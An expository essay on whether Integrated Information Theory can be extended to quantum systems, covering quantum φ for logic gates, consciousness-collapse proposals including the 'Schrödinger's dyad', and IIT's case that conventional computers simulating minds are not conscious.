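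A Toffoli gate can compute the same function as a classical AND gate, but their outputs have different causes. When the classical gate outputs 0, the most irreducible cause is that one of its inputs was 0 (the two inputs tie), with a φ of about 0.28 ibit. When the Toffoli gate's third output is 0, the cause under the quantum definitions is that one of the inputs and the ancilla were both 0, with a φ of 0.5 ibit. Without the ancilla, the output specifies nothing about the two inputs, because a random ancilla would have made the output random.

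Leaving the ancilla out of the analysis would restore the simpler picture, but Albantakis and colleagues reject this because it relies on an outside observer's view of what matters in the circuit. They say that ancillas typically can't be treated as fixed background conditions either. The same problem arises for NOR gates and any other logic in which inputs converge, so the CNOT gate is an exception in having the same causal structure in both the quantum and classical descriptions. Albantakis and colleagues suggest grouping whole quantum circuits into "black boxes" that could serve as macroscopic units, or finding a framework that explains how well-defined classical probabilities emerge. For now, the quantum formalism covers reversible processes and the classical one is mostly used for irreversible ones, so there are few cases in which to compare them.

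Even between two classical scales, which one scores higher can depend on how noisy the units are. Mayner and colleagues compare two small units, each approximating an AND gate with error probability p, with a single larger unit that is on only when both small units are on. With the revised φs, the pair scores higher when p is below 0.096, and the larger unit scores higher from there up to 0.5.

Under the revision, deterministic systems score zero. A unitary gate takes a pure state to one particular pure state, so if the definition carries over in the obvious way, every isolated quantum system in a pure state scores zero too. Mayner and colleagues don't discuss unitary gates, but they do say that quantum mechanics provides indeterminism at the smallest scale, most clearly in collapse models. In those models, though, a state specifies almost nothing about its cause, so the quantum level might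 score lower than the macroscopic level with or without collapse. This might not hold, because hidden variables could restore the causes, and a subsystem's next state is no longer certain once it becomes entangled with its surroundings. The claim that the macroscopic level scores higher remains untested at the quantum level until someone defines φs for quantum systems and calculates it.

### Rourk's hybrid mechanism

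Rourk (2023), in *Comment on Albantakis et al*, objects that logic gates are the wrong example for biology. Rourk, an independent researcher, thinks the brain is more likely to be a hybrid computer in which quantum processes and ordinary neural signals work together. In the proposed mechanism, electrons would tunnel through ferritin, an iron-storing protein, between large dopamine neurons that receive signals from all over the cortex. This tunneling would route energy to the few neurons that then fire and select an action. Rourk compares this to energy transfer in photosynthesis, distinguishes it from theories based on the collapse of the quantum state, and suggests extending IIT to cover it. Rourk's sketch of a model still has parameters with unknown values.

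Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023), in *Reply to Rourk, C. Comment on Albantakis et al*, take no position on whether the quantum mechanism Rourk proposes exists. They say that if it matters at the scale of experience, it belongs in the causal model, and that its variables already look discrete enough for IIT. They recommend building a toy version to find out. Rourk proposes a quantum process that contributes to consciousness alongside neural activity, whereas they want to compare two descriptions of the same neural interactions, one in terms of neurons and the other in terms of the quantum processes that make up those neurons.

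The reply also states that the quantum formalism applies to all finite-dimensional quantum channels, including measurements and noisy processes. But the original paper's rule for causes works only for unitary evolution. Rourk's tunnelling is incoherent, so the rule probably does not cover it.

### Whether Φ is defined for any physical system

Barrett and colleagues argue that IIT has a problem even without quantum mechanics. Its formulas need the probability of each next state given the present state alone, but for many ways of dividing a system into units and time steps, the present state does not determine that probability. For example, suppose a device cycles through three internal states and shows a light only in the third. Someone who sees that the light is off can't tell whether it will come on next, but someone who also knows whether it was off a moment ago can. Described only by its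 light, the device has a memory, which makes the description non-Markovian. IIT has to find a maximum over all possible descriptions, so a single non-Markovian one is enough to leave that maximum undefined, and Barrett and colleagues say that typical models of brain dynamics are non-Markovian. Giving equal weight to every possible past history doesn't always help, because the results may not converge as the history gets longer.

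This objection is weaker if there is a lowest level without memory. Mayner and colleagues' procedure builds the probabilities for large units from those for small ones, and gives an answer for the device with the light once its three internal states are known. The quantum state of an isolated system determines its next state, so a completed quantum version of IIT might provide such a level. Barrett and colleagues would still be right that nobody has carried out the search, and they report that no one has computed φs or Φ for a realistic model of any physical system. The toy systems in the literature have units that update in step and are assumed to have no smaller parts. Measurements on actual brains, such as the complexity of the electrical response to a magnetic pulse, are proxies for Φ, with no known bound on how far they might be from it.

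Barrett and colleagues' last objection is that IIT needs separate units and time steps, while general relativity, electromagnetism and the standard model of particle physics all describe continuous fields in continuous time. Moving to qubits doesn't remove the mismatch, because the 2023 formalism is limited to finitely many basis states. Continuous variables can't simply be inserted into the formulas either, because IIT calculates its probabilities by assuming that all states are equally likely beforehand, and no uniform distribution exists over a quantity with an unlimited range. They therefore think that IIT needs to be reformulated in terms of fields, perhaps by assigning experiences to configurations of the brain's electromagnetic field.

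In the reply to Rourk, Albantakis and colleagues explain that discrete units follow from two commitments of IIT, "operational physicalism" and "operational reductionism", which imply that cause-effect power should account for everything we can manipulate and observe. A process that physicists describe as continuous would have to be made discrete before the analysis, and the best step size would be the one that maximizes integrated information. This position is coherent, but it assumes that a maximum exists. Barrett and colleagues point out that the values might keep growing as one divides a variable into more and more states, in which case no scale would maximize integrated information.

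## Does the result bear on consciousness in quantum or classical computers?

Quantum computers contain mechanisms with positive φ, such as CNOT gates. Ordinary chips do too, such as COPY-XOR gates. Without a quantum version of φs, we can't tell from the 2023 values whether a quantum computer is conscious.

Entanglement raised the φ of the CNOT pair from 1 ibit to 2, but Albantakis and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that consciousness depends on entanglement or collapse. In Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's Orch OR theory, by contrast, collapse causes consciousness. A classical example supports Albantakis and colleagues on entanglement. If a classical device has two outputs that are both the XOR of its two inputs, every permitted cut makes both outputs random, so the pair of inputs has a φ of 2 ibits without entanglement. Entanglement also cannot raise φ above the usual limit.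 Under a unitary gate, cutting a mechanism off completely from n qubits loses at most n ibits, and the minimum partition never loses more than the complete cut.

In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues write that entanglement could add another form of integrated cause-effect power, and they name quantum computers as a future subject for IIT. This is a conjecture about whole systems, and they have not yet tried to calculate the effect.

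### Consciousness as a cause of collapse

One proposal would make a quantum computer's performance depend on consciousness. In standard quantum mechanics, a state evolves smoothly until someone measures it, then collapses at random to one outcome. The theory does not define what counts as a measurement. *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (Chalmers and McQueen, 2021) develops the physicist Eugene Wigner's idea that consciousness resists superposition. In their proposal, when a brain is about to enter a superposition of two experiences, its state collapses to one of them.

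Superpositions of conscious states can't be banned outright, because of the quantum Zeno effect. A quantum system has to pass through superpositions of two definite states to change from one to the other, so if superpositions of conscious states were impossible, someone who was unconscious could never wake up. Chalmers and McQueen therefore make collapse gradual, adapting a theory by the physicist Philip Pearle. Pearle compares collapse to two gamblers who start with $60 and $40 and bet a dollar at a time on coin tosses until one is broke. The gambler who starts with $60 wins 60% of the time. The weights of the states in a superposition fluctuate in the same way until one state has all the weight, which reproduces the usual quantum probabilities. In Chalmers and McQueen's version, the weights fluctuate faster the more the superposed experiences differ.

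They measure that difference with IIT's "Q-shape", a description from the previous version of the theory that lists the cause repertoire, effect repertoire and φ of every subset of a system. Φ alone would not be enough, because seeing a green screen and seeing a blue one might have the same Φ, and a superposition of the two should still collapse. For quantum systems, they assume a completed form of the 2018 formalism. Using the 2023 formalism instead would generally change the predicted collapse rates, because the two give different values of φ for the same CNOT gate.

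IIT attributes some consciousness to very small feedback systems, so a quantum computer could enter superpositions of experiences. If these collapse, a large enough quantum computation would break down even with perfect shielding from noise. An experimenter could look for interference, the sign that a superposition has survived. A 2016 experiment put a quantum gate into a superposition of swapping two qubits and leaving them alone, but Chalmers and McQueen think it doesn't count as a test, because the two qubits were not in a feedback loop. They suggest that trapped ions might provide such a loop.

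They say they are exploring the theory rather than endorsing it, and that it would be foolhardy to bet against larger superpositions. If interference persisted in a suitable loop, it would refute the combination of IIT with rapid collapse, but not IIT itself, which makes no claim about what causes collapse. A supporter of the collapse theory could also propose that collapse is slower or that consciousness requires a minimum Φ.

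### Schrödinger's dyad

In April 2026, McQueen and colleagues published a detailed study of what the collapse theory requires. Their test system is the pair of state-swapping units, which they call a dyad. If A starts in |0⟩ and B in |+⟩, the dyad is in an equal superposition of 00 and 10 one step later, and they call this system Schrödinger's dyad.

The state of A determines half of the dyad's Q-shape, and the state of B determines the other half. States that differ in one unit, such as 00 and 01, are therefore closer together than states that differ in both, such as 01 and 10. The collapse theory requires superpositions of distant states to decay faster than superpositions of close ones.

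In the standard mathematics of collapse, an operator assigns a number (an eigenvalue) to each state. A superposition of two states decays at a rate proportional to the square of the difference between their numbers. McQueen and colleagues prove that a single operator cannot give the right rates for the dyad. The argument is short:

- Take the state with the smallest number, say 00. Its two close neighbours, 01 and 10, are equally far from it, so their numbers must exceed its number by the same amount.
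- 01 and 10 then have the same number as each other, so a superposition of them never decays.
- But 01 and 10 differ in both units, so their superposition should be among the fastest to decay.

The same contradiction arises whichever state has the smallest number, because the two close neighbours of any state differ from each other in both units. The four states are like the corners of a square, but a single operator assigns them positions on a line. If the operator assigned 2, 0, 4 and 6 to the states 00, 01, 10 and 11, for example, a superposition of 01 and 11 would decay nine times as fast as one of 00 and 01, although each pair differs in only one unit.

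Additional operators solve the problem for the dyad. McQueen and colleagues say that three are enough for its four states, but the Q-shapes they list form a flat square, so two should be enough, one for the state of A and one for the state of B. This solution is specific to the dyad, so they assign an operator to each component of the Q-shape as a general rule for tracking every possible difference in experience. The dyad has three subsets (A, B and AB), each with two probability distributions over four states and one value of φ, which makes 3 × (4 + 4 + 1) = 27 operators. In the quantum version, density matrices with 16 real parameters each replace the distributions, giving 3 × (16 + 16 + 1) = 99. A classical system of three units with three states each would need 385. These totals are upper limits, since some components may depend on others.

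A large number of operators isn't fatal in itself, because Pearle's theory has one for the density of mass at every point in space. The more serious difficulty is what the operators would have to depend on. Mass density is a fact about the actual state of a system, whereas a Q-shape depends on how the system would behave in states it is not in. McQueen and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind remain possible but will be much harder to test than their supporters had suggested. (McQueen is a co-author of both papers.)

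Schrödinger's dyad is no longer a test case in IIT 4.0. In each of the four states, each unit specifies a cause and an effect in the other unit, which contributes 1 ibit to Φ, and the overlap between that cause and effect contributes another. Φ is therefore 4 in every state, and the structure is the same. Superposing these states does not superpose different experiences, so the collapse theory gives no reason for the system to collapse. Larger systems can have different structures in different states, but the number of overlaps to track grows quickly. One three-unit example in the IIT 4.0 paper has 60, and a five-unit example has more than 13,000. Under the 2025 revision of φs, the dyad is not conscious, because it is deterministic.

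A further doubt is that Schrödinger's dyad might have a single structure of its own instead of a superposition of two, because the 2023 quantum measure treats |+⟩ as one specific state. Applying the measure's definitions to the swap with A in |0⟩ and B in |+⟩ gives each unit a φ of 1 ibit over the other, the same as for definite 0s and 1s. McQueen and colleagues allow for a single structure, noting that a particle's spin can be in a superposition of up and down along one axis and still have a definite direction along another. They leave the dyad's interpretation to a more developed IIT.

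### Photons or locations?

McQueen and colleagues also describe a way to build the dyad. Two photons travel through optical cables that cross without touching and then lead back to the start. Horizontal polarization stands for 0 and vertical for 1. If the units are the photons, each photon's polarization depends only on its own past, so the pair has no integration. If the units are the locations A and B, the polarization at each location determines the next polarization at the other, so the pair is integrated.

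Φ is supposed to be an objective property of the apparatus, so IIT cannot accept both descriptions. McQueen and colleagues choose the locations, citing IIT's principle that "what exists is what exists the most". But each photon is still a candidate on its own. The same paper describes the simplest conscious system in IIT 4.0 as a single unit that determines its own next state. By the paper's method of counting, each photon would have a Φ of 2. IIT would choose between one system with a Φ of 4 and two systems with a Φ of 2 each by comparing their φs, which the paper does not do. It is also strange to say that the pair acts as a whole when the photons never interact.

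### IIT's case against conventional computers

IIT's proponents reached a definite answer for classical computers without using quantum mechanics. In *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), Albantakis and Tononi argue that consciousness depends on a system's causal structure, not its behaviour. A 1965 theorem of Krohn and Rhodes implies that any computation can generally be carried out without feedback, although this may be impractical. Since IIT requires feedback for consciousness, it implies that a machine could behave exactly like a person and experience nothing.

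Real computers do contain feedback, so the argument that they are not conscious depends on how engineers lay out the hardware. Albantakis and Tononi expect the hardware to divide into many small modules instead of forming one integrated whole. They say this holds whatever software the computer runs, because a simulated brain has no causal structure apart from the hardware's. However, they think a silicon brain with the same causal structure as a human one would be conscious in the same sense, so consciousness would not require biology.

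Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested this expectation on a small computer of 117 units, which they designed to simulate a target system of four binary units, P, Q, R and S. Data registers hold the current state of the simulation, and program registers hold the rules that give the target's next state. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of several inputs, looks up the next state, and a clock determines when the registers change. The computer needs eight updates to simulate one step of the target, but it reproduces the target's sequence of states indefinitely.

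The four target units form a single complex. The computer as a whole has a φs of zero and splits into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less. When the researchers reprogrammed the computer to simulate a different four-unit system, the new target's structure differed substantially from the first one's, but the computer's structures stayed simple and much the same. Grouping the computer's parts into larger units did not reproduce the target's structure either. The same design can be extended to simulate any system, so Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate human behaviour, and possibly even the neurons of a brain, without having the corresponding experience.

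IIT still implies that there are tiny experiences inside the computer, since a complex with a Φ of 6 has more than the dyad's 4, but none has the structure of the simulated system's experience. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes IIT as potentially more liberal about machine consciousness than its rivals, since it implies that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious and that engineers could build highly conscious ones. Marshall and colleagues limit their result to standard architectures, in which causal interactions pass through a few central bottlenecks. They plan to study neuromorphic computers, which imitate the parallel organization of nervous systems.

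The four target units in the demonstration follow deterministic rules, so under the 2025 revision of φs the target would score zero, just as the whole computer does. Showing the contrast again would require repeating the analysis with units that behave partly at random. Marshall and colleagues propose to add such randomness when they simulate a target on a neuromorphic computer.

### What the quantum calculation leaves unchanged

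The 2023 quantum paper neither supports nor weakens this argument. It covers only φ, and it analyzes causes only for reversible evolution, whereas conventional computers constantly overwrite stored data, which is irreversible. Its method was designed to agree with the classical one, so their agreement is not independent evidence about computers.

A completed quantum version of IIT could still change part of IIT's verdict on computers. Findlay and colleagues treat the 117 units as the smallest parts of their computer, but a real logic gate is made of electrons and atoms. If φs were highest among these, IIT would locate consciousness at that smaller scale. This would give little reason to think a simulated mind is conscious, though, because the structure would presumably reflect the physics of the chip and have little to do with the program.

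### The functionalist reply

Computational functionalists hold that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, whether those computations run on neurons, transistors or qubits. On this view, if the four-unit system and its 117-unit simulation perform the same relevant computation, either both are conscious or neither is, and their different φs values only show that φs doesn't measure consciousness.

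*Can artificial systems become conscious?* gives a recent version of this reply, directed at the claim that consciousness needs biology. It accepts that simulated and biological processes differ physically but argues that this difference alone does not make biology necessary, because the two can perform a similar function. Confidence in machine consciousness is no longer unusual among computer scientists. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2025 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that AI systems are already conscious.

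According to IIT, the physical difference that matters for consciousness is causal structure. To support this, Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star in *Consciousness* (2014), noting that the simulated star does not bend space-time around the computer. A functionalist can answer that a simulated calculation is a calculation. The star comparison works only if consciousness is more like gravity than like calculation, which is the point in dispute. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to AI consciousness, identifies the same premise in IIT, that functionally equivalent systems can differ in causal structure and that consciousness depends on this structure.

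Experiments may not be able to settle whether a computer is conscious. According to the unfolding argument (Doerig et al., 2019), a feedforward network can replace one with feedback and give the same outputs. The two would give identical reports about their experience, so no experiment based on reports could confirm that only the one with feedback is conscious. Albantakis objects that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, and that the replacement would lack this check. That is a good reason to begin with human reports, but it isn't independent evidence that the replacement has no experience, because saying the check is missing already assumes this.

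For a functionalist, moving a program between a classical and a quantum computer would affect consciousness only if consciousness depended on speed. A quantum computer can solve some problems much faster, but it cannot compute anything that a classical computer couldn't compute with enough time and memory.

If consciousness causes collapse, an experiment could distinguish the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness from IIT's view that consciousness depends on the causal structure of the hardware. Chalmers and McQueen suggest running a detailed simulation of a human brain on a quantum computer and looking for interference. If the right computation is enough, interference should disappear when the simulated brain enters a superposition of different experiences. If IIT is right, the simulation should affect interference only through what it does to the hardware. If consciousness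 doesn't cause collapse, both views predict the same interference, so the experiment can't distinguish them.
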